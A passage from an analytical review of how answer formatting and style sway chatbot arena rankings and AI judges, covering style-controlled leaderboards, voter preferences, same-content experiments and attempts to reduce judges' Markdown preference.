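The choice of features made a large difference. Under full control, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten places or more. The correlation with the raw scores was 0.931 under full control and 0.967 under formatting control on the same battles. GPT-5.3 rose 18 places under formatting control and 43 under full control, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell 19 and 48 places. An arena that publishes a single adjusted ranking has chosen which features to control on its readers' behalf.

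Controlling for length and formatting shifted ranks on the live leaderboard by similar amounts. Zilinskas and colleagues recorded these ranks on 27 July 2026, when the leaderboard covered 112 models and about 242,000 reactions.

| Model | Raw rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium (2508) | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
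| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |

The researchers picked these models as illustrations, so the table doesn't show how far a typical model moved. The live counter includes ties, which the study dropped, and uses a later release of the data. GPT-5.3's rise to first place is therefore not a direct check on its 43-place rise in the study, although the model moved up in both.

### Style shifts and sampling error

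Rankings would move somewhat even without style control, because a different sample of voters would produce different scores. On Arena's text leaderboard of 16 October 2025, a version of Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1,484 points with a margin of error of 7, based on 9,408 votes. If two models each have a margin of 7 and their errors are independent, the gap between them has a margin of about 10 points. The 28-point style advantage in the earlier example is almost three times that margin.

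Collecting more votes reduces the sampling error in an arena score but doesn't separate the effect of style from the other qualities voters liked. With four times as many votes, the 7-point margin of error would shrink to about 3.5, but a model that gained 28 points from long, formatted answers would still gain 28.

The raw and adjusted scores come from the same votes. If a model happens to be judged by generous voters, both of its scores go up, so the difference between them is less noisy than either score. On Compar:IA, formatting control changed the scores of 87 of the 116 models by a statistically significant amount. Zilinskas and colleagues tested the changes in score but not the changes in rank, which also depend on the scores of neighbouring models.

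The reversal at the top of SEAL Showdown is also too large to be sampling error. In the raw ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place and GPT-5 Chat was second, which under Scale AI's ranking rule means that their confidence intervals did not overlap. After full style control, GPT-5 Chat led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 53 points, with margins of error under 10 points on each score. Lower down, only 3 points separated Gemini 2.5 Flash in eighth place from o3 in ninth, so a swap between those two would mean little.

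First place can be just as unstable. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 votes could change the top model. They looked for the most influential votes, and removing two at random would rarely change the leader, so the result describes a worst case and not ordinary sampling error. Still, when so few votes can decide the lead, a swap between first and second place after style control is weak evidence that style had inflated the old leader's score. Grok-2 mini's fall from sixth to 18th is much harder to attribute to a handful of votes.

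The published margins of error may be too narrow. Compar:IA's release doesn't identify users, so Zilinskas and colleagues had to treat every battle as independent. If one person who loves bold text cast 50 votes, those votes counted as 50 separate opinions. Resampling the votes in whole-week blocks, which allows for changes in the models and users over time, widened the interval for bold only a little, but it can't correct for people who vote many times.

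## What arena voters respond to, and why

Style control changes model rankings because voters, on average, favour certain kinds of presentation. On Compar:IA, the most consistent formatting preference is for bold text. This preference is much stronger in some conversations than others, which gives some clues about why formatted answers win.

### Which kinds of formatting win votes

Most of the formatting estimates shrank when Zilinskas and colleagues added length and several language measures, such as readability, to their regression. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer leads by one standard deviation in a feature.

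| Feature | Formatting only | With length and language |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

In an otherwise even battle, 19.0% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to 54.3%, and 11.0% higher odds raise it to 52.6%. The estimate for bold didn't fall because the second regression covers fewer battles, since the formatting-only estimate on those same battles was 20.4%.

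Length had a separate estimate of 8.3%. The estimate for vocabulary variety was larger, at 16.8%. The researchers measured variety as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words. Because the window size is fixed, the measure barely depends on answer length.

When Zilinskas and colleagues left the terms for each model's strength out of the full regression, the estimate for bold rose from 11.0% to 29.1%, because models that win often also tend to use more bold.

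This problem affects an analysis of Chatbot Arena by Liu (2026), who tried to predict the winners of 98,000 battles with a regression on 11 style features, ignoring the meaning of the text. Given a random winning case and a random losing case, the regression ranked the winning one higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the best predictor, followed by bold text and paragraph structure. Extra bullets slightly lowered the predicted chance of winning.

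Liu's regression doesn't control for model strength, so he checked battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points. Style still predicted winners there, but its accuracy fell to 58.5%, compared with 53% for predictions based on the models' win rates. Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched is too strong, because 58.5% isn't far above guessing and the better-formatted answer may also have had better content.

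Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used an algorithm to find the features instead of choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the differences between two answers as a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems.

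In the remaining Chatbot Arena votes, Movva and colleagues found that using headings, lists and bold text raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points at equal length. Bold text had a much smaller effect on Compar:IA, where it raised the odds of winning by 19.0%, or about 4 points of win rate. But the 19 points are the combined effect of several kinds of formatting, and Movva and colleagues didn't control for model strength.

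The effect was even larger in Community Alignment, a dataset in which using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points. A single language model wrote all the candidate answers, so differences in model strength can't explain this. However, the figure excludes pairs that didn't differ on this feature. The model also had instructions to write answers reflecting diverse values, so the bulleted and unbulleted answers could also differ in content.

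The weak results for lists on Compar:IA and in Liu's analysis don't necessarily conflict with this, because both count list items. Voters might care whether an answer has a list but not how many items it has.

### First answers and longer conversations

On Compar:IA, 88.7% of votes came after a single question and answer. Zilinskas and colleagues let each formatting effect differ between these battles and those where the user wrote at least two messages.

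| Feature | One user message | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +30.1% | +7.4% |
| Headers | +11.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% |
| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% |

(These estimates cap extreme differences between answers, so they are comparable with each other but not directly with the 19.0% for all battles.)

Four of the five changes were statistically significant, the exception being lists. With length and language in the regression, bold still fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. Vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%, which could be chance.

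Users choose whether to continue a conversation, so a weaker preference for bold text in longer conversations does not show that the length caused it. Someone who wants a quick explanation may vote at once, while someone fixing a broken program keeps going until it works and then votes for the model that fixed it. They could have valued bold text differently from the start. Zilinskas and colleagues found almost the same contrast after letting the effects vary by topic, which makes subject matter an unlikely explanation, but a user's goal is hard to infer from a topic label.

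The way the researchers counted formatting may also contribute. They added up the bold passages in everything the user had seen before voting. A lead of 12 bold passages is therefore all in one answer if the user votes after the first reply, but in a longer chat it may be spread over three or four answers, where it would be less noticeable. This can't be the whole explanation, because list items would be spread out in the same way and the estimate for list items hardly changed.

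### What people ask for

Zilinskas and colleagues also sorted the opening prompts by task, using French keywords. An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Task | Battles | Bold | Headers | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | +7.3%* | −1.0% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | +9.6%* | −6.1%* |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +6.3% | +13.1%* |
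| Ideas | 4,408 | +19.1%* | +13.3%* | +6.4% |
| List or table | 2,956 | +7.8% | +16.9%* | +16.8%* |
| Summary | 2,943 | +34.7%* | +10.2% | −4.5% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −0.7% | −1.5% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +3.0% | +23.2%* |
| Maths | 1,472 | +16.3% | +1.5% | +10.3% |

Bold was clearly associated with winning in explanations and advice but had no detectable association in translation, where there is rarely a key phrase to emphasize. Code blocks helped in coding tasks but hurt in writing tasks, so their near-zero estimate across all tasks seems to be an average of opposite effects.

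Responses with code blocks also did well on translation tasks. The box may make the translated text easier to find and copy, though nobody has tested this.

The keyword sorting is crude. About a third of prompts ended up in "other", and nobody has checked the rules against human labels. The researchers made 45 estimates, including those for lists and emoji, without correcting for the number of tests. About two would pass the threshold by chance, and 17 did. Most of the marked results are probably real, but any one of them could be due to chance.

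The results were more uniform when sorted by subject. The estimate for bold was positive in all 14 subjects, from 15.0% in education to 43.9% in law and 63.7% in politics. The subjects with less data have wide confidence intervals, three of which include zero, so the order of the subjects isn't reliable.

### Why formatting might win

Voters may have these preferences because they skim and pick whatever stands out, because they take formatting as a sign that the model worked harder, or because they find formatted answers easier to use. Arena voters may also like Markdown more than most chatbot users do. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions.

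If voters skim, formatting they can see at a glance should matter more than qualities they have to read to notice, and its advantage should shrink when they spend longer on the answers. Skimming is plausible because reading both answers in full can take a long time for an unpaid volunteer. The median answer on Compar:IA had 691 tokens, so at 0.7 words per token and 240 words per minute, two such answers would take about four minutes to read.

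The results for vocabulary variety are harder to explain by inattention. Noticing that an answer repeats itself takes some reading, yet vocabulary variety had a larger association with votes than bold text did. The association was also stronger for long answers, which people presumably skim the most (16.5% higher odds, against 4.5% for short answers). Voters who skim might still notice specific terms and names, so these results are evidence against pure inattention but don't prove careful reading. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest recording scrolling and the time spent on each answer, with users' consent, which would test for inattention directly.

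If voters treat formatting as a sign of effort, other signs of effort should win votes too, and formatting should help most when voters can't judge the content themselves. Scale AI found that answers with longer loading times tended to win more often on SEAL Showdown, which fits the first prediction, but those answers may also have been better in ways Scale AI didn't control for.

The high estimates for bold in law, politics and health would also fit the effort explanation, since many people struggle to check answers on those subjects. But code blocks reduced votes in writing tasks. If voters rewarded any visible sign of work, even misplaced code blocks should have helped.

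If formatting wins because it is useful, it should win on tasks where it helps the reader. The results by task fit this best, with code blocks helping coders and bold text helping people who want an explanation. Usefulness can also explain votes that don't depend on accuracy. Most prompts on SEAL Showdown needed no more than school or undergraduate knowledge, and only 4.0% were reasoning tasks. When both answers to an easy question are right, it makes sense to vote for the one that is easier to read.

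Zilinskas and colleagues connect the preference for bold with research on signalling, the use of headings and emphasis to direct readers to important material. They suggest that these cues influence votes most when a voter knows little else about the two models. After several messages, the voter has also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. The researchers propose testing this by randomly adding or removing formatting while keeping the content fixed, and predict a larger effect on votes after one message than after several.

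That experiment would show whether formatting causes wins, but not whether the formatting is useful or merely impressive. Bold text that only looks professional would also lose influence once voters had better evidence. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure some benefit besides the vote.

### Who votes

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes the site's voters as a large community of "model enthusiasts". If the preference for formatting comes from enthusiasts' unusual tastes, it should be weaker among other people.

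Arena data offer little help in explaining why voters respond as they do, because they include little information about the voters. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, notes that conversation datasets such as Chatbot Arena's lack stable user identifiers or detailed information about users. Compar:IA's voters chose to take part, and its release doesn't include their age, education or work.

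More is known about the users of SEAL Showdown. About 32% live in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe, and 56.6% have a graduate or professional degree. These users also favoured formatting and length. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its opponent won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Education evidently doesn't remove the preference. It might weaken it, but Scale AI didn't report the separate results for people with less education that would be needed to tell.

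The best evidence that arena voters aren't unusual in this respect comes from Community Alignment, the dataset in which paragraphs did much worse than bullets. *PRISM-X* reports that the dataset's 233,000 comparisons come from representative samples in five countries. Its participants were doing a research task rather than using a chatbot for their own purposes, but they weren't a self-selected group of enthusiasts.

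Movva and colleagues also found a preference for structured formatting over prose in other datasets, but preferences about tone were much less consistent. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, whereas participants in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, strongly disliked it. The voters and setting therefore seem to affect preferences about tone more than preferences about formatting.

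### How much voters differ

An average preference for bullets can hide many people who dislike them. Community Alignment identifies its participants by number, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how the preference varies from person to person. They gave each participant $a$ a separate coefficient for prose over lists and assumed that these coefficients follow a bell curve:

$$\beta_a \sim N(\beta, \tau^2).$$

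Here $\beta$ is the average preference, estimated at $-0.37$, and $\tau$ is its standard deviation across people, estimated at $0.42$. The average person preferred lists, but someone 0.88 standard deviations above the average ($0.37/0.42$) would have no preference. On a bell curve, about 19% of people lie above that point, close to the 18% that Movva and colleagues estimate prefer paragraphs. The figure depends on the assumed curve, so it isn't a count of people who consistently voted for prose.

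People disagreed about this more than about any other feature in the dataset. The next largest standard deviation was 0.22, shared by several features, including environmental content. The differences were also stable enough to help predict new votes. The researchers learned a personal coefficient for prose from up to 16 of a participant's conversations, then predicted that person's votes in other conversations. Accuracy, measured as in Liu's analysis, improved by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but random noise in the earlier votes wouldn't have produced it.

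Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, report far larger differences among Chatbot Arena users. They used an early release of votes that let them group battles by user, and picked the 115 of 13,383 users who had voted in at least 25 battles. They ranked the models separately for each of these users and compared each ranking with the one from everyone's votes.

The average correlation between a user's personal ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model. Under Bradley-Terry, 57% of users had correlations below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that an overall leaderboard is misleading for most users.

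Much of this disagreement could be noise. Each user wrote 59 different prompts on average, and the data covered 20 models. If each prompt produced one battle, each model would appear in about six of a person's battles. Even with evenly matched opponents of known strength, six battles leave a standard error of about 0.8 in log-odds, or 140 points on the Elo-style scale. That is more than the 105-point gap between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo in December 2023, so two people with identical tastes could easily end up with very different rankings.

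Small samples are a particular problem for the Bradley-Terry model. If a model wins all of its few battles, the regression can keep improving the fit by raising that model's estimated strength without limit. Elo ratings start at the same value and move a little after each battle, so they stay closer together. This may explain much of the gap between 0.43 and 0.04, which came from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues test whether the correlations differ from zero, but it would be more useful to compare them with the correlations expected if all 115 people had the same tastes.

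They also predicted personal rankings from the topics and writing style of each user's prompts. Compared with giving everyone the average ranking, this cut the error by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley-Terry scores. But the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers had used the same 18 to choose the model's design, so the real gains are probably smaller.

None of this measures anyone's taste in formatting. Two users could rank models differently because one asks about history and the other asks for jokes.

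### The case against crowd voting

Surge AI's *LMArena is a cancer on AI* argues that voters reward appearance over accuracy. It claims that they skim for two seconds, don't check facts, and prefer long answers with bold headers, bullet points and emoji even when they're wrong. Surge and Arena both have a commercial interest in this dispute. According to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, Surge publishes benchmarks that help it sell research, data or evaluation products, while Arena's main asset is its public leaderboard.

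Surge gives two examples of voters choosing a false answer. In one, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. In the other, it claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. Voters missed these errors, but the examples don't show that formatting was why. Surge attributes the cake-pan vote to the answer's confident appearance.

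Surge's main statistic is that its staff disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes they reviewed. If the votes were a random sample without ties, voters would have agreed with the staff slightly less often than a coin toss would. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how Surge chose the votes, how it treated ties, and how often its own reviewers would disagree with each other.

Chiang and colleagues got a very different result when they introduced Chatbot Arena in 2024. They asked Berkeley graduate students to review a sample of battles without knowing which model wrote which answer, and to check facts with a search engine. Voters agreed with these experts in 72% to 83% of cases, not far below the 79% to 90% agreement between two experts. But Chiang and colleagues had an interest in the outcome too, and their sample set GPT-4-Turbo against weaker models. Experts and voters can agree on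 such battles because one answer is plainly better. Formatting is more likely to sway the vote when two strong models give similar answers, which the researchers didn't test.

Surge's essay makes a stronger case with Llama 4 Maverick. When asked what time it was, the version Meta entered in the arena gave a long reply with bullets, bold text and emoji. The Decoder reports that Meta later acknowledged optimising a version for the arena, and that the unoptimised model did significantly worse there. Voters evidently preferred something about the tuned version. It may have been the formatting, but the replies were also long and cheerful, and we can't tell from the difference in scores which of these traits mattered.

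Arena's defence rests partly on the purpose of its votes. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which replies to a different critique, describes the company's mission as truthful and scientific evaluation "grounded in real-world uses". On this view, the preferences of people with their own questions are worth measuring even if experts would choose differently. But these people also want correct answers, so the defence is weakest when a voter didn't notice a mistake.

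The other part of the defence is style control, though LMSYS acknowledged that deciding what counts as a distorting factor is partly a matter of interpretation. Surge dismisses such corrections as attempts to repair votes that were worthless to begin with. That goes too far for formatting, since a regression can estimate and remove its average advantage even if individual voters are careless. But the regression can't correct for inaccuracy because it has no data on which answers are true, so a vote for an answer that recommends the wrong cake pan still counts as a win for the model that wrote it.

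## Experiments that change only the formatting a judge sees

Formatting and content are hard to separate in arena votes, so some researchers use same-content pairs instead. They take one answer, change only its formatting, and ask a learned judge which version is better. If the judge picks the formatted version far more than half the time, the formatting is probably the reason. This method avoids a problem with style control, which can attribute the effect of better content to formatting.

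Most learned judges in these experiments preferred Markdown, some of them in more than nine pairs out of ten. Some researchers call a preference for attractive presentation "beauty bias", which *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists among the biases reported in earlier studies. It is less clear how much people share the preference for Markdown, because two studies that asked them got very different results.

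### How a same-content test works

To test bold text on the disk-space answer, a researcher would delete the asterisks around "Size", "Used" and "Avail", change nothing else, and show a judge both versions. Repeating this with many answers gives a win rate for bold text. If the judge had no preference, that rate would be about 50%, and with 200 pairs it would fall between about 43% and 57% in 95 out of 100 experiments.

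A high win rate for formatted responses is evidence of a format preference but not, by itself, of format bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) write in *From Lists to Emojis* that an unbiased model should have a win rate close to 50%, but this is true only if formatting has no value.

The win rate also doesn't measure how much the preference would matter in an ordinary battle. Suppose a reward model adds 0.05 to the score of any answer with bold text. Bold text then wins 100% of same-content pairs, since nothing else separates the two versions. But under the formula used to train reward models, a lead of 0.05 corresponds to a win probability of only 51%, and almost any difference in quality would outweigh it. A same-content win rate of 90% therefore can't be compared with the gain of about 4 points that a typical lead in bold text brought on Compar:IA.

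Pairs of responses meant to differ only in formatting can end up differing in other ways. Deleting asterisks is mechanical, but turning bullets into prose requires rewriting. Researchers usually give that job to a language model, which may also change the wording, and wording affects AI judges' verdicts.

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) measured the effect of wording with SciStyleBench, a set of 600 research ideas in 15 versions each. None of the versions tests layout. Some are wordier, more confident or more visionary than the original, and others add or remove substance. When four general-purpose AI judges scored the ideas, the scores for a restyled version and a simple paraphrase differed by 0.566 points on average. This average ignores direction, so it includes random variation and doesn't show that the judges preferred any particular wording.

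People also checked whether the rewriting had preserved the ideas. A simple paraphrase kept the scientific substance in 97.5% of 40 pairs, while the most promotional rewriting kept it in 87.5%. So even a careful "same-content" dataset is likely to contain a few pairs with different content.

The order of the answers can also distort the result. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test in which AI judges compared a correct answer to the same answer with a single bullet mark in front, always in the same order. A preference for whichever answer comes first can then look like a preference for or against bullets. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results solves this. The score also depends on the length of the text after the bullet, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The test is also a poor example of list formatting because it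 uses only one bullet in front of one sentence.

Researchers must also decide whether to allow ties. When both versions have the same content, "no difference" is often the most sensible verdict, and a judge that can't give it may choose based on formatting instead. But if ties count as half a win, a 75% win rate can mean that the judge chose the formatted version in three-quarters of the pairs, or that it chose it in half and called the rest ties.

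### Bold text and lists in 2024

Zhang and colleagues collected answers to Chatbot Arena prompts from seven small open models. They kept the answers that used a particular pattern, such as bold text, and made a second version of each without it. They tested 200 pairs per pattern and counted ties as half a win. The table shows how often each judge chose the version with the pattern.

| Judge | Kind | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
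|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | AI judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | Model trained to write judgements | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| Pairwise-model | Model trained to compare two answers | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model that scores several qualities | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX | Standard reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias | FsfairX after training against other biases | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
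| Zephyr | Chatbot whose training implies a score | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |

The judges in the table date from 2023 and 2024, so it is not a guide to current ones. It does show that a judge can favor one kind of formatting but not another. ArmoRM chose bold text in 98% of pairs but had no measurable preference for lists. Zhang and colleagues think ArmoRM depends less on formatting because it scores several qualities of an answer separately. That might explain why it had no preference for lists, but it doesn't explain its preference for bold.

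OffsetBias shows that training against some biases can strengthen others. It starts from FsfairX and adds training data meant to correct several known weaknesses, though not formatting preferences. The preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

FsfairX rejected the emoji version in 85% of pairs, which is a strong preference against emoji. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe it as unbiased about emoji because the emoji version won less than half of the pairs. Zephyr likewise showed a preference against bold, choosing the version without it in 62.5% of pairs. Training a chatbot with either judge could discourage formatting that readers find useful.

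Deleting the marks can also damage an answer's layout. In one of the paper's examples, the solution to a trigonometry problem has short bold titles, such as "Understanding the Concept". Without the bold, the titles become stray lines that few writers would leave in a plain answer. Restoring the bold moved the answer above a slightly more rigorous one in GPT-4's ranking. Some of the high win rates for bold may therefore come from judges rejecting a broken layout, and those judges might have accepted well-written prose.

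The paper also compares preferred and rejected answers in existing datasets, using votes from Chatbot Arena and GPT-4's choices on AlpacaEval. Both people and GPT-4 favoured longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger and, unlike people, it also favoured emoji and links. The answers arena voters preferred averaged 192 words, 20% more than the ones they rejected. The answers GPT-4 preferred averaged 325 words, 36% more than the ones it rejected.

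This comparison is weaker evidence than the same-content pairs, because people and GPT-4 judged different answers to different prompts. Every AlpacaEval comparison also included an answer from GPT-4. If GPT-4 had judged the same arena battles as the voters, its preferences might have been closer to theirs or further from them.

### Markdown against prose in 2025

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared Markdown answers with prose answers rather than with stripped Markdown. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both versions of an answer to each of 50 questions. Five AI judges then saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025.

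He reports a signed preference, which is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose. It runs from −1 (always prose) to +1 (always Markdown). Without ties, Gemini 2.5 Pro's +0.76 would mean that 88% of verdicts favored Markdown and 12% favored prose.

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 questions | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
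| Maths and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

GPT-4o's +0.10 averages a preference for Markdown on some topics with a preference for prose on others, so it doesn't show indifference. The figures for individual topics are rough because each topic has only ten questions, but the low values for creative writing are probably real because they appear in every column.

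The topic results suggest that the judges partly respond to whether formatting suits the task, since a general preference for Markdown would also appear in stories. Soumik says the judges may be responding to a real readability advantage in technical answers. The pattern is milder in Compar:IA votes, where the estimated effect of bold is smaller for writing tasks than for explanations or code.

### Whether people share the preference

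Soumik nonetheless concludes that four of the five judges are biased, because people favored Markdown much less than the judges did. He and one volunteer read 30 of the pairs in random order and picked the version they would rather read and use. The table compares their choices with the judges' verdicts on the same pairs.

| | Markdown | Prose | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | 0% |
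| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% |

Soumik gives the human figure a margin of error of 13 points, so it could be anywhere from 44%, a slight preference for prose, to 70%, a clear preference for Markdown. Soumik considers the result robust because even 70% is well below the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

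The margin of error is too narrow because it is calculated as if the 60 verdicts came from 60 different people. One of the two annotators chose Markdown in 63% of pairs and the other in 50%, and they agreed on only 16 of the 30 pairs. Movva and colleagues found that people differ more in their taste for lists than in any other preference the study measured, so another two annotators could easily have given a very different average. Soumik excluded a third volunteer's results because that person had picked the first answer every time.

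The comparison with the judges also has problems. Soumik puts Llama only 17 points above the human figure, but Llama's verdicts included many ties and the human votes included none. If ties count as half, Llama's preference is 85% and the gap is 28 points. Llama's signed preference was also much higher on these 30 pairs (+0.70) than on all 50 questions in both orders (+0.40). The 30 pairs may have been unusual, or the judges may have seen the Markdown version first, as in Soumik's original dataset.

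Two people can't settle what readers in general prefer. Estimating that preference rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 385 independent verdicts. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes a larger check for other suspected biases, such as judges' deference to authority. Three graduate students rated 250 pairs of answers for each bias on a five-point scale, where 3 meant that the two answers were equivalent. The researchers then tested whether the average rating was within 0.3 of 3. This kind of test can provide evidence that people see no difference, which a small study can't do merely by failing to find one.

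A larger sample would still measure only what people like. Someone might like the bulleted version of the disk-space answer without understanding it any better, or dislike how it looks but find the command faster.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) got a very different result with a larger group of judges. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each to be more structured, and then had it rewrite that version to be less structured. The judges compared the two rewrites. This is better than comparing a rewrite with the original, because any polish GPT-4o adds should appear in both versions.

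(The paper's appendix prints the wrong instruction for the second step. It asks for the removal of language that agrees with the user, exactly as in the separate test of flattery. This looks like a copying error, since the results would make little sense if both versions had kept the same structure.)

Models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. The researchers also recruited people in the United States and Britain, collected three judgements per pair, allowed ties, and took the majority verdict. The four reward models disagreed with the human majority in about 13% to 15% of pairs, the lowest rate for any of the study's five features. For vague answers and technical jargon, the rate was above 50%. The reward models chose structured answers as often as people did. If the 89.5% is the reward models' average, as seems likely, the human majority also chose structured answers about 90%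 of the time.

Low disagreement with people doesn't show that the reward models favoured structure only when it was useful. If people chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, a program that always picked it would disagree with them in 10.5%, less often than the reward models did. A better test would include enough questions where people prefer prose.

Taking the majority of three verdicts exaggerates a preference. If each person chooses structure with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority chooses it with probability

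$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

For $p = 0.8$ the formula gives about 0.90, so a majority figure of 90% could come from individual readers who choose structure 80% of the time. But for Soumik's 57% it gives only 60%, so majority voting explains little of the difference between the two studies.

The materials and instructions may explain more. Bharadwaj and colleagues used single-sentence questions, while a fifth of Soumik's questions asked for creative writing. GPT-4o may also have reorganised answers when told to make them more structured, which could improve more than their layout. Participants were also told to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses", which would have encouraged them to notice the lists.

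Isolating a feature can also make it more noticeable. In a sample of the reward models' training data, where the two answers also differed in content, the more structured answer was preferred in 65.5% of the pairs that differed in structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest people respond more strongly to structure when little else distinguishes the answers. If so, same-content tests overstate how often formatting decides an ordinary comparison, for both people and learned judges.

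The study by Bharadwaj and colleagues deserves more weight than the other human study because it had many more participants. It is good evidence that a strong preference for lists is not unique to machines. But it tested only structure, and we can't tell from either study whether people would want as much Markdown as Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 favoured.

### Reasoning, rubrics and warnings about style

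Soumik also tried to reduce the judges' preference for Markdown by changing how they worked. Asking a judge to reason step by step before its verdict had the largest effect, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's signed preference from +0.76 to +0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from +0.68 to +0.49. Without ties, the two judges would still choose Markdown in about 80% and 75% of pairs, respectively.

Even these reductions are uncertain. If the two runs had used separate sets of pairs, the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.2, more than either reduction. Both runs used the same pairs, so the real margin is probably smaller, but 50 questions are too few to measure the size of the improvement precisely.

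When the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and conflicting verdicts counted as ties, the preference for Markdown changed by at most 0.06. We would expect a small change, because a judge that prefers the Markdown answer in both positions gives consistent verdicts.

Soumik's most elaborate method combined this swapping with step-by-step reasoning and a rubric for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. It slightly lowered the Markdown preference for Gemini 2.5 Pro (to +0.74) and Llama (to +0.35), but raised it for Claude Sonnet 4 (to +0.73).

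On MT-Bench, the same method raised Claude's agreement with human labels from 58.0% to 69.5%. A judge can therefore agree with people more often while its format preference stays the same or grows. Developers who choose a judge by this agreement won't necessarily get one that is less influenced by formatting, especially if the labelers like formatting too.

Soumik recommends converting answers to a common format before judging them, or telling the judge to disregard formatting, but doesn't test either suggestion in his main results. Ji and colleagues tested a similar instruction, asking judges to consider the influence of style before scoring, but their experiment was about wording, not layout.

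The instruction made Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, a worse judge. The average difference between its scores for a restyled idea and for a paraphrase rose from 0.639 to 0.746. It scored a plainly written strong idea above a promotional weak one in 77.3% of pairs, down from 90.0%.

Results for other judges varied. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had no background literature to consult, the instruction cut its sensitivity to wording from 0.487 to 0.257, but the share of pairs in which it identified the idea with more substance also fell, from 76% to 48%.

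A judge that gave every answer the same score would have no format preference, but it would be useless. OpenReviewer, one of the judges in the experiment, came close to this. With a fixed set of background papers, its scores barely changed with wording, and it never scored the better idea higher. Anyone trying to reduce a judge's format preference therefore also needs to test whether the judge can still tell good answers from bad ones.

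Ji and colleagues had more success with a separate model trained to identify an idea's style and describe it to the judge. With this help, Qwen3.5-4B's sensitivity to wording fell to 0.380, and its recognition of stronger ideas rose from 80% to 89%. The gain may not carry over to Markdown, but a similar helper could be trained on pairs of responses that differ only in formatting.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, offer a possible reason why rubrics have limited effects. They asked 21 AI judges, including several recent ones, to compare 50,013 ordinary pairs of answers with different content, both overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and correctness. Among the 19 judges without severe position bias, when two judges chose different overall winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. They mostly differed in how much weight they gave each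 attribute.

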